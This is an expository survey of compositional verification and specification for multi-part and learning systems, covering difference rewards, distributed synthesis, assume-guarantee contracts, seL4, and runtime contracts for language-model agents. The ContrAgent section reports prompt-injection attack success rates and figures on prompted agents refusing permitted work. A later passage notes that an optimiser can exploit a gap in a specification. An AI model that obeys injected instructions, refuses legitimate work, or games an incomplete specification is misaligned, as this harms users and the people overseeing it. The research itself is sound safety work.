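Sun and colleagues also built a partly automatic method and tried it on a cruise control system. A designer still chooses the parts and how they connect. Software then works out the range for each variable. This range must include every value that could occur in operation but can't exceed what suppliers can build. The researchers report that designers usually divide requirements by hand, relying on experience, so mistakes often stay hidden until engineers assemble and test the parts.

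### Splitting the goal or splitting the solution

Computer scientists can sometimes generate a controller automatically from its specification, a process called synthesis. Wiltsche distinguishes two ways to synthesise controllers for a system with several parts. In predecomposition, designers divide the global specification, and software then synthesises each part from its own local specification. In postdecomposition, software synthesises one controller for the whole system and then divides it into parts.

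Like checking a system part by part, dividing the specification first keeps the number of states down, but it helps less when the parts must exchange more information. A controller with 30 yes-or-no variables can have about a billion states. If designers split it into three parts with ten variables each, plus two per part for communication, no part has more than 4,096 states. If every part had to track all the variables of the other two, each could again have about a billion states.

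Designing one central controller for the whole system first avoids committing to a division too early, but the controller may be impossible to split. For example, it might steer one of two robots using information that only the other robot's camera captures. Separate controllers may therefore be unable to satisfy a specification that a central controller could, unless designers add communication between them.

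Wiltsche divided the goal first, writing the local specifications by hand and fixing in advance which robots would negotiate with each other and about what. This ruled out some forms of cooperation, but it produced controllers that provably find their targets. The guarantee depends on the robots having an accurate map and the building not changing, which are strong assumptions for a search-and-rescue operation. Wiltsche knew of no general, systematic way to divide specifications. Researchers have since automated this step for some restricted formal languages, according to a review by Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

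### Parts that nobody can specify

All these methods need a specification for each part, and for some learned parts nobody knows how to write one. An autonomous car, for example, has a component that distinguishes people from other objects in camera images. A formal specification of that component would have to define mathematically what a person looks like.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the learned part of a system may not need its own specification. They advise designers to specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, or at least of a larger subsystem that includes the learned part. For instance, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Designers can state this rule precisely without mentioning machine learning. The rule also helps them focus on the errors that matter,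 since mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian does not break it if the car keeps clear of both. Engineers who want to test the image recogniser alone can use an approximate "likely specification", which software infers from examples of the component's behaviour.

An end-to-end specification is easier to write, but verifying it is still hard. To prove that the car keeps its distance, engineers need mathematical models of city traffic and of the neural network. Seshia and colleagues list both as open challenges, and wrote in 2017 that nobody yet had a theory of compositional design for AI-based systems like those for digital circuits. They propose that designers identify assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to guarantee safety, and that the car check these assumptions as it drives. This helps only if the checks are reliable. If the car looks for obstacles with the same network it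 is trying to check, an object the network misses could cause a collision without triggering a warning.

### Dividing the goal through rewards

When the parts learn, designers can divide a goal by giving each part its own reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which individual rewards would lead a large group of learning agents to a high score on one measure of the whole system. Rewarding every agent with the global score is simplest, but in a large group one agent's actions have little effect on that score compared with the actions of all the others. The score therefore gives an agent little information about whether its own choices helped.

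Wolpert and Tumer's solution is now known as the difference reward. Agent i receives

D = G − G(without i)

where G is the global score and G(without i) is what the score would have been if agent i had been absent. Subtracting the second term removes much of the variation caused by other agents. It also keeps the agent's interests in line with those of the group. Nothing agent i does can change the score the others would have achieved without it, so if the others keep doing the same thing, any action that raises its own reward by one point also raises the global score by one point.

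Suppose two drones can survey either of two zones, worth 10 and 4. A zone counts only once, however many drones survey it. Both drones are in the zone worth 10, and one of them is deciding whether to move.

| Reward rule | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the same zone share its value | 5 | 4 |
| Every drone gets the whole global score | 10 | 14 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

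If two drones split the credit for a zone worth 10, each receives 5 and would get only 4 by moving to the other zone, so both stay and the total remains 10. Under the difference reward, a drone gets 0 for staying, because the other drone would have surveyed the zone anyway, and 4 for moving, which raises the total to 14. Rewarding each drone with the whole global score would also work here, but with a hundred drones, the effects of the other 99 could easily obscure the four extra points.

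The difference reward measures the effect of one agent's choice at a time. If both drones calculated that moving was worth 4 and left together, the total would fall to 4. The drones can also get stuck. Suppose a third zone is worth 20 but takes two drones to survey, and the drones are earning a total of 14 in separate zones. Going there together would raise the total to 20, but a drone that went alone would earn nothing, so neither has a reason to go first.

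Early experiments used the bar problem, in which agents choose when to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* used these experiments to illustrate that a form of difference reward can be as well aligned with the group's goal as the global score and much easier to learn from.

Developers now use similar rewards to train teams of language models. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) studied teams in which several models answer a question and a router picks one answer to use. One rule rewards only the model whose answer the router picks. In their example, the router picks model 1's answer 80% of the time and model 2's otherwise, and a correct answer scores 1. If both answers are correct, this rule gives model 1 an average reward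 of 0.8. A difference reward gives it 0, because the team would have done just as well without it. If only model 2 is correct, model 1's difference reward is −0.8, because its presence reduces the team's expected score from 1 to 0.2.

Ben-Gal and Tong proved that rewarding only the chosen model trains it to be chosen, partly at its competitors' expense. Giving every model the team's reward avoids this bias and, on average, pushes training in the same direction as a suitable difference reward. The difference reward can therefore help only by reducing noise. In an experiment with nine models, the models learned faster with a difference reward than with the shared reward, and training with the difference reward remained stable at twice the learning rate. With three models, Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference between the rewards. These results match what Wolpert and Tumer's argument about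 large groups would predict, but they come from only two team sizes.

Calculating a difference reward requires working out what would have happened without the agent. A robot in a swarm can't observe this, so it has to estimate how much it hinders other robots. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) warns that such estimates can be surprisingly brittle. When the researchers replaced the difference reward with each robot's self-interested reward, one learning algorithm performed much worse. A modular algorithm performed as well as before, and the researchers could not explain why.

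With a team of language models, developers can often find out how much one contribution mattered by running the team again with that contribution changed, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out. This can take a lot of compute, because the models may have to generate long texts again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses less compute by estimating how the result would change if one agent's contribution were missing and the others stayed fixed. Research on such teams is still at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training language models, found only six papers on teams of agents among the 69 it covered.

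A difference reward also reproduces any mistake in the global score. If the designers counted a zone as surveyed once a drone entered it, each drone would learn to enter the most valuable unoccupied zone, whether or not it took useful pictures.

### What the worst cases imply

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that there is no general algorithm for turning a global specification and an architecture into a program for each part. Their result concerns specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request eventually gets a reply". No algorithm can decide, for every such specification and every architecture, whether suitable programs exist. The problem is undecidable even for two processes with different inputs, as *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) explains. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine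 for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

The difficulty comes from how information is distributed among the parts. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), the standard problem is decidable if designers can rank the parts so that each has all the information about the system's inputs that the parts below it have. It becomes undecidable once two parts each have information that the other lacks. Two robots with separate cameras are in this position unless they share their camera data.

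This rules out a procedure that works for every case, but many individual cases can still be solved. Such robots may still be able to work together, and designers may be able to prove that they do. Wiltsche avoided the problem by dividing the specification by hand before synthesis. Another method, bounded synthesis, searches only for programs up to a fixed size. The search always ends, but if it finds nothing, the designer doesn't know whether a larger program would have worked.

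The result also depends on how researchers model communication. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) lets processes exchange information whenever they synchronise, which avoids what it calls "simple (and unrealistic) reasons for undecidability". *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) uses this model to give an algorithm for hierarchical systems, such as a server with many clients, if the specifications are local. But each further level of the hierarchy adds another exponential to the worst-case running time.

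Planning for a team is also hard when an algorithm exists. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman considered agents that share a goal but see different parts of the situation. A central planner knows the rules and probabilities in advance and must decide what each agent should do after every sequence of observations it might make. Bernstein and colleagues proved that determining whether any plan can reach a given score is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a limited number of steps. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). In the worst case, the time probably grows as an exponential of an exponential.

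Their proof uses a game about tiling a grid. Each agent sees the position of one square, but not the position the other agent sees, and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they see the same square and name different tiles, or see neighbouring squares and name tiles that don't fit together. To be certain of never losing a point, they need to agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. A short game can therefore require a very large plan, because 20 bits are enough to identify any square in a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, which has more than a million squares in total.

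If the agents could freely share all their observations, the planner could treat them as a single agent, which is an easier problem, though still a hard one. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that researchers probably can't solve team problems just by converting them into single-agent problems and applying existing methods. But the theorem concerns optimal plans in the worst case, so designers may still find good plans for ordinary tasks. Learning with difference rewards doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents may learn a plan that isn't optimal.

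### Writing specifications from callers to callees

Computer programs have a natural hierarchy because functions call other functions to do parts of their work. Engineers can specify each function by a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Writing these conditions for thousands of functions takes a lot of effort. It is even harder when an AI agent wrote the program and no human developer knows what each function is meant to do.

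FM-Agent (Ding, Wang and Chen, *FM-AGENT*, April 2026) uses a language model to write the specifications. Earlier tools inferred a function's specification from its code, so if the code contained a bug, the specification could describe the bug as correct behaviour. FM-Agent instead starts from the function's callers, because the way they use its results shows what the function is supposed to do.

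Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a C compiler that Anthropic produced using its coding agent Claude Code. One function in the compiler recognises C's reserved keywords. To save time, it rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". When a model wrote the specification from the function's own code, it included the 16-character rule as a requirement. The specification based on the calling function required the keyword function to recognise the standard keywords, which exposed the error.

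FM-Agent first maps which functions call which. It then works down from the functions where the program begins, specifying each function only after the functions that call it. When functions call each other, it specifies them at the same time. The language model also uses the function's code and background knowledge, such as the C standard. If several functions call the same one, its specification must cover every situation in which they call it and meet all their requirements. For example, if one caller needs a sorted list and another needs a list without duplicates, the function must return a sorted list without duplicates.

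The model then checks each function separately. It works through the code in small blocks, describing in ordinary language what must be true after each block, and assumes that any functions the code calls meet their own specifications. If the final description doesn't guarantee the postcondition, FM-Agent records a possible bug. It then tries up to ten times to write an input for the whole program that triggers the bug, and reports the bug only if it succeeds.

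Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems written by AI agents: the C compiler, a machine-learning framework, an operating system and a database engine. Together they contained 277,000 lines of code and 8,549 functions. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in about two days, including 339 in the compiler. It used 3.4 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process). The developers had already tested three of the systems extensively.

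A simplified version that wrote specifications from the code alone found only 57 bugs in the compiler. But this version also left out the block-by-block reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from working top-down.

FM-Agent finds bugs but can't prove that none remain, and it handles only sequential code, which runs one operation at a time. Its specifications can also be wrong. A function at the top of the program has no callers, so its specification depends partly on its own code, and an error in a caller can lead to a wrong specification for the functions it calls. Running a test on the real program filters out many false alarms, but when a system has no trusted version to compare against, FM-Agent checks the test result against its own specifications.

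Developers who write specifications by hand disagree about which direction is better, and Ding and colleagues give two reasons why some prefer to work bottom-up. First, people who wrote the code usually know what each function is for, so a bug is less likely to mislead them. Second, they don't have to begin with a precise specification of the entire system. They can specify the small functions first and reuse those definitions when they specify the functions that call them. This suits methods that verify a system one layer at a time, with the proof of each layer relying on the layer below.

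## Proving the parts and joining the proofs

FM-Agent checks each function assuming that the functions it calls work as specified. Contracts extend this idea to any kind of component. For example, if a smoke detector triggers a door lock, the engineer checking the lock can write down what the lock needs from the detector and leave someone else to check that the detector provides it.

### Contracts and the basic rule

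*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) represents a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the component's assumptions about its inputs and G is its guarantees about its outputs. If the assumptions fail, the component meets its contract whatever it does.

The basic rule for joining two proofs is:

if M1 ensures P whenever A holds, and M2 ensures A, then M1 and M2 together ensure P

Suppose the smart home must unlock its front door within 15 seconds of smoke reaching the hall. This requirement is P, the lock is M1 and the smoke detector is M2. Assumption A is that a fire signal reaches the lock within 10 seconds of smoke reaching the hall. One engineer proves that the lock always opens within 5 seconds of a signal, so it ensures P whenever A holds. Another proves that the detector always meets the 10-second limit, so A holds. The house therefore meets P, although nobody has examined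 the lock and the detector together.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule is sound for communicating programs. In the house example, suppose the lock and detector could together break P. A allows everything the detector can do, including its part in that failure, so the first engineer would have found the failure when checking the lock against A.

The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever two programs together ensure P, the rule can prove it using some assumption. The proof uses M2 itself as the assumption. That choice saves no work, because the first engineer would have to consider the detector in full detail. A useful assumption leaves out most of the detector's workings and keeps the one fact that matters to the lock.

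Contracts also let engineers replace a part without redoing the other proofs. One contract is stricter than another if it guarantees more and assumes less, according to *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024). If the original detector signals within 10 seconds from 0 to 40 °C, a detector that signals within 8 seconds from −10 to 50 °C can replace it. A detector that signals within 2 seconds but works only above 15 °C can't, because the house may be colder.

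The lock and detector together have their own contract. It no longer assumes that a signal arrives, because the detector supplies one, but it still assumes that the hall is between 0 and 40 °C. Software such as *Pacti* (2023) can calculate such combined contracts.

Dividing a system can make a proof easier to find. To prove that a system never reaches a bad state, engineers often look for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and rules out the bad state. Inductive invariants for large systems are notoriously complicated because they must stay true after every step that any part can take. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) instead look for a simpler invariant for each part, using that part's contract. When every part has one, the local invariants together form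 an inductive invariant for the whole system.

Dardik and Kang's main example is a protocol in which a coordinator tells several databases to commit or abort a transaction, and no two databases may end up disagreeing. An engineer can check the databases without considering how the coordinator tracks their replies, by assuming that it never sends both orders and never sends "commit" until every database is ready. Dardik and Kang also tried their method on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that was beyond all existing automatic techniques, and found an invariant with some human help.

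### When assumptions form a circle

In the basic rule, the lock depends on the detector but the detector doesn't depend on the lock. Proofs can go wrong when two parts depend on each other. Suppose the lock guarantees that the door will eventually open, assuming the alarm eventually sounds, and the alarm guarantees that it will eventually sound, assuming the door eventually opens. A lock that waits for the alarm and an alarm that waits for the lock both meet their contracts. If the engineers used each part's guarantee to justify the other's assumption, they would conclude that the door opens and the alarm sounds, but both devices could wait forever, even during a fire.

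*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an even simpler counterexample, with two components that can do anything and any property that some behaviour would violate. Each component trivially ensures the property if the engineer first assumes it, but nothing guarantees that the property holds.

Engineers can often repair circular reasoning by taking account of time. Suppose two warehouse robots must never exceed 1 metre per second. Each robot's contract requires it to obey the limit at the next moment if the other has obeyed it up to now, and both robots start at rest. Neither robot can be the first to break the limit, and they can't both break it for the first time at the same moment, because in either case the other would have obeyed it until then. By induction, both obey the limit forever.

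This argument works for properties that a system can violate only at a particular moment. It doesn't work for the lock and the alarm, because a device that keeps waiting never violates an "eventually" requirement at any identifiable moment.

Wiltsche used induction over time to justify the contracts between his search robots. The technique goes back at least to Misra and Chandy in 1981, cited in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022). Another solution is to order the parts so that each depends only on earlier ones. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) develops a circular rule for parts that behave randomly with uncertain probabilities.

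A sound circular proof may be more convenient than a non-circular one, but it doesn't necessarily prove more. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows how to efficiently convert proofs that use the circular rules it defines into non-circular proofs and back. Unsound circular proofs are still a danger in practice. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn hardware engineers to watch for circular properties when they use commercial model-checking tools.

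### Proving a whole stack

A proof about a program also depends on the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the processor, which carries them out. A bug in either could make the program behave in ways the proof ruled out. In end-to-end verification, engineers verify all these layers together. Each pair of neighbouring layers shares a specification that works like a contract. The definition of a programming language, for example, sets out what programmers may rely on and what the compiler must deliver.

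In a blog post, *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that if engineers prove the whole stack within a single proof system, they need to trust only the top and bottom specifications. This matters because the specifications in the middle can be enormous. The definition of a popular language may fill a book, while one page might be enough to specify a small program. If engineers had to trust the whole book, each extra layer would add risk, because a mistake anywhere in it could invalidate the result.

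Chlipala's example is a program that tries to read the 101st element of a list of 100. C leaves the result undefined, which allows the compiler to do anything. Suppose the programmer proves the program correct assuming that such a read returns a safe default value, while the compiler's developers prove the compiler correct assuming that the read is undefined. The compiler may then alter any code after the read and even remove the program's safety checks. Each proof is valid by itself, but the combined system is unsafe because the two proofs use different definitions of C.

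If the teams have to join their proofs, they must agree on one definition, and they will discover the mismatch whichever one they choose. If they decide that the read returns a default value, the compiler's proof fails because the compiler doesn't provide that value. If they leave the read undefined, the program's proof fails because the programmer can no longer show what happens afterwards.

A mistake in the language definition can remain only if the final theorem doesn't depend on it. For example, the definition might misdescribe an operation that the program never uses. Such a mistake could still matter for another program or property. The middle specifications are lemmas, or intermediate results in a longer proof, and Chlipala points out that a sceptical auditor needn't read them.

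A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For an end-to-end proof, this includes the top specification, the description of the hardware at the bottom, and the program that checks the proof. Chlipala worked on an internet-connected lightbulb with a proof that covers all its digital parts, from the application down to the processor. The proof for a later project, a garage-door opener, covers only the software but includes a cryptographic protocol that lets only the owner operate the door.

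His argument is convincing for mistakes between layers, but it doesn't make the top specification easier to write. If the garage door's specification covered only who may operate it, the proof would still hold for a door that closed on somebody underneath. Chlipala also acknowledges that existing proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layers below, whereas AI agents will have to deal with uncertainty and may run on hostile platforms.

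### The precedents of seL4 and HACMS

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

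Researchers later extended the proof down to the machine code for some processors, so that users no longer had to trust the compiler. They also extended it up to security properties, such as the guarantee that a program can't change another program's data without permission. The trusted base shrank as the proof covered more of the system, which is consistent with Chlipala's argument.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Engineers verified only some of the onboard software. On the helicopter, they put unverified software, such as the camera's, in its own compartment and relied on seL4 to isolate it from the rest of the system. They also used contracts to check the overall architecture.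 DARPA then gave professional attackers control of the camera's compartment, and they could not break out of it.

HACMS is encouraging for bottom-up design because one local guarantee, that compartments stay separate, limited the damage that many unverified parts could do. But this guarantee covers only interference between compartments, so a verified kernel would run a flight controller with a badly chosen goal as reliably as one with a good goal.

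### Learned parts and their targets

Engineers could prove seL4 correct because they could reason about its code. A policy that comes from reinforcement learning is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it should work. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives each learned part a contract that sets a minimum probability of success.

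In the main example, an agent must cross a labyrinth with a probability of at least 0.95. Each room has its own subsystem, which learns only to cross that room. The subsystem's entry conditions are the states in which it may start, and its exit conditions are the states in which it must finish within a time limit. Its contract requires it to reach an exit state with at least a specified probability from every entry state. When one subsystem hands over to another, all of the first's exit states must be among the second's entry states, so that the second always starts in a state its contract covers.

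A high-level model represents the labyrinth only by its handover points. In this model, running a subsystem with target p takes the agent to the next point with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p. Neary and colleagues proved that if every subsystem meets its target, the real system is at least as likely to succeed as the model predicts.

Suppose the route has three rooms and the agent gets through each with probability 0.98. It then crosses all three with probability 0.98³, or about 0.941, which is below the required 0.95. If the rooms have equal targets, each target must be at least the cube root of 0.95, about 0.983. Multiplying is valid even if how the agent leaves one room affects its chances in the next, because each room's target holds for every permitted way of entering it.

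The targets don't have to be equal. If the agent can't do better than 0.96 in one room, it can compensate by reaching about 0.995 in each of the other two. If it can't do better than 0.94 there, even perfect performance in the others isn't enough, and it needs a different route.

Software makes these revisions automatically. It calculates the lowest targets that would satisfy the overall requirement, picks a subsystem that falls short of its target, trains it, measures the result and calculates the targets again. Once a subsystem has used up its training budget, the software treats the measured performance as the best that subsystem can do.

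In the experiment, the shortest route went through rooms containing lava, which ended the attempt if the agent touched it. One lava room had a target success probability of 0.97, but the agent's movements were partly random and the subsystem for that room reached only 0.88. The software then switched to a route that avoided the lava and trained five subsystems for it, each with a target of about 0.99. Five probabilities of 0.99 multiply to 0.951, just enough for the whole task. The whole process took fewer than 2 million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy that learned the entire task. Neary and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, because their method starts with knowledge of the entry and exit conditions.

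The theorem requires each target to hold from every entry state. The researchers roughly estimated success rates, as they acknowledge, by running each subsystem 300 times from randomly chosen entry states. A subsystem that succeeded in 294 of 300 runs would have a measured rate of 0.98, but one with a true rate of 0.97 would do at least that well about one time in five. Three rooms at 0.97 give only 0.913. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, although random sampling could still miss a rare entry state from which the subsystem usually fails.

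Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extended the method to agents that see only images of their immediate surroundings. They also reused trained subsystems in new tasks. In one case, before the agent had taken a step in the new environment, the software correctly predicted that a new combination of subsystems would meet its requirement.

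### Contracts for teams of learning agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies the same idea to agents with different abilities. In its example, a chess king, knight and rook move around a maze, pressing plates that open gates so the king can reach a throne. Each contract describes a job, such as pressing the yellow plate, and sets a time limit and a required probability of success. It doesn't name an agent, so any piece that can meet the contract can take the job.

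The software assigns the jobs, trains the pieces, measures how well they do, and reassigns jobs or changes the route. At one stage the king succeeded in pressing the first yellow plate only 1% of the time. The software switched to another route through the maze and later gave some of the king's new jobs to the knight.

Klukas and Neary also compared their method with others on three benchmarks, training a team five times on each. Their teams succeeded in all the final evaluations. In a small timing test, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The success rates are again estimates, which Klukas and Neary distinguish from certified lower bounds. The method carries out one job at a time and assumes that idle agents don't get in the way. That assumption holds in the maze, where pieces can share a square, but a parked robot in a warehouse could block an aisle.

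When agents act at the same time, whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do. A common safeguard is a shield, a component that blocks any action that could lead to a safety violation. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the team earns the most when the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent has a separate shield that must account for anything the other might do, both shields have to block 1, and the team loses its best option. If the second agent is committed to choosing 0, the first agent's shield can safely allow 1.

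In a larger team, these commitments can depend on one another in a circle. An earlier method avoided circles by ordering the agents. Adalat and colleagues allow circles but check the whole set of commitments at once. They first check that the commitments together imply the global safety rule. Software then starts with every state in a model of the environment and removes those in which an agent has already broken its commitment. It also removes any state where it can't give each agent a list of allowed actions such that every combination of those actions leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. If the starting state remains, the shields can keep the team safe forever, because each allowed combination of actions leads to another safe state.

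In one test environment, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without commitments, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors, since either of the other agents might step off its plate. Once both are committed to staying on their plates, the runner can go through.

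Adalat and colleagues tested six environments. In three of them, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule. Where ordinary shields did work, the contracts let teams earn higher rewards. In the largest cases, the software considered up to 12,001 sets of commitments and certified up to 390. The safety guarantee requires a finite model that matches the environment in every respect relevant to the rule, which would be hard to build for a city street.

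### Combining proofs with tests

Many systems contain some parts that engineers can prove correct and others that they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and outside assumptions, such as a manufacturer's guarantee, to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification. If one contract holds with probability at least 0.99 and another with probability at least 0.97, both hold with probability at least 0.99 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.96. This bound holds even if the two contracts tend to fail together.

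Their first example is a car that must brake automatically to keep its distance from the car in front. It has three distance sensors:

- a radar, which the manufacturer guarantees to be accurate if the car in front is wide enough
- a laser, which the manufacturer guarantees to be accurate if there is no rain or snow
- a camera that uses machine learning and has no guarantee

The car uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate, because it is either one of their readings or a camera reading that lies between them. Engineers can therefore prove, without analysing the camera, that the car judges distance accurately in these conditions. These conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, so the whole testing budget could be used for the other 65%.

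After eight hours of tests with the combined method, Vin and colleagues could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole car for the same time gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence level. The combined method exceeded that bound within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying beside a wall in the wind, the combined method raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate.

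The researchers wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, which was about as complex, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the AI's work, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and a separate program checks the proofs. If AI can do the same for large systems, verification could become practical for software that would never justify 20 person-years of work. Both examples are simplified, however, and the bounds depend on the sensor guarantees being correct. The bounds also apply only to the simulated systems, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

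### Contracts for language-model agents

An AI agent based on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to send an email or issue a refund. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check these calls against contracts while the agent works, and don't try to prove anything about the model itself. Their system, ContrAgent, started from software by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work.

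One ContrAgent contract requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42. If the agent has approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call. It also tracks earlier actions, so it can catch a refund that is within the limit but comes before approval. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent and may suggest what to do first, so the agent has a chance to finish the task properly.

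Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
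| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer, but their main drawback was that they also led it to refuse permitted work. ContrAgent almost entirely avoided this problem. With a weaker model, the prompt's safety score fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's remained at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent better at completing tasks.

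The contracts missed more when Xiao and colleagues applied them to recordings of agents running 23 different models. ContrAgent caught about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. To check whether it had misread the recordings, the researchers corrected its most influential reading, but this raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. They concluded that nearly all the misses happened because no contract covered what the agent had done.

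They found a similar limit with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Using recorded attacks on agents running 22 models, they estimated that contracts would cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent or changed what it told the user, which a system that checks tool calls can't stop.

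### What a local proof leaves open

A proof shows that a part's guarantee can't be violated in the model while the assumptions hold. But if the designers left out a requirement, a strong optimiser can still exploit the gap. For example, the front door must unlock within 15 seconds of smoke reaching the hall, and a lock that never locks meets this requirement. A learning system might well settle on that solution, and the proof would still be valid.

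The designers could add a requirement that the door stay locked when there is no fire. But checking the lock against its contract would not have shown them that this requirement was missing, and it cannot show whether others are. A system can also cause harm even when every part meets its specification, which is one reason some AI safety programmes aim to specify the whole system as well as verify its parts.

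An assumption about the surroundings may also be wrong. The smoke detector's guarantee applies only between 0 and 40 °C, and a fire could heat the hall above 40 °C before much smoke arrived. The detector could then fail without breaking its contract, and the proof about the door would no longer apply when people needed to get out. ContrAgent reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, but this warning helps only if it comes early enough for somebody to act.

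Estimated probabilities depend on the test conditions. Suppose three subsystems each reach the target of 0.983 in tests, and the agent then moves to a labyrinth with more slippery floors, where each succeeds only 95% of the time. The probability of crossing all three rooms falls to 0.857, even though the subsystems have not changed and the original test results are still correct. The bound for the braking system also depends on how often the simulation produced rain, snow and narrow vehicles, so a manufacturer could not simply reuse it in a country with longer winters.

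## Judging the steps instead of the result

Nobody can write a formal specification for most of the work people give to language models, such as a literature review or a plan for a bus network. But a person may still be able to tell whether a small piece of that work is right, such as the estimated cost of one bus route. Designers can then keep the bottom-up structure but replace the proof of each part with a judgement by a person, or by a model trained to judge as a person would.

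### Splitting a question and reassembling the answer

*Factored Cognition*, a guide from the research organisation Ought, defines the term as breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the same idea into a training method called iterated amplification.

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. An AI could learn to imitate people's verdicts, but those may be poor, and evidence about how such systems turn out takes a decade to arrive. In iterated amplification, a person instead answers the question with the help of several copies of the AI:

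1. The person asks a subquestion that would help, such as which design would cost more to build.
2. A copy of the AI answers it, and other copies answer further subquestions about usefulness and risks.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict.
4. The AI trains to give that verdict directly, without the subquestions.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can do alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it then learns to answer those too. Meanwhile, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to take part every time. The objective is implicit in the person's choices, so nobody writes a reward function. These choices include value judgements, such as how much extra cost a better service would justify.

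Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the AI sees a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and it has to work out where an item ends up after many moves. To find the item's position after 32 moves, it can ask where the item is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. With this method, the AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

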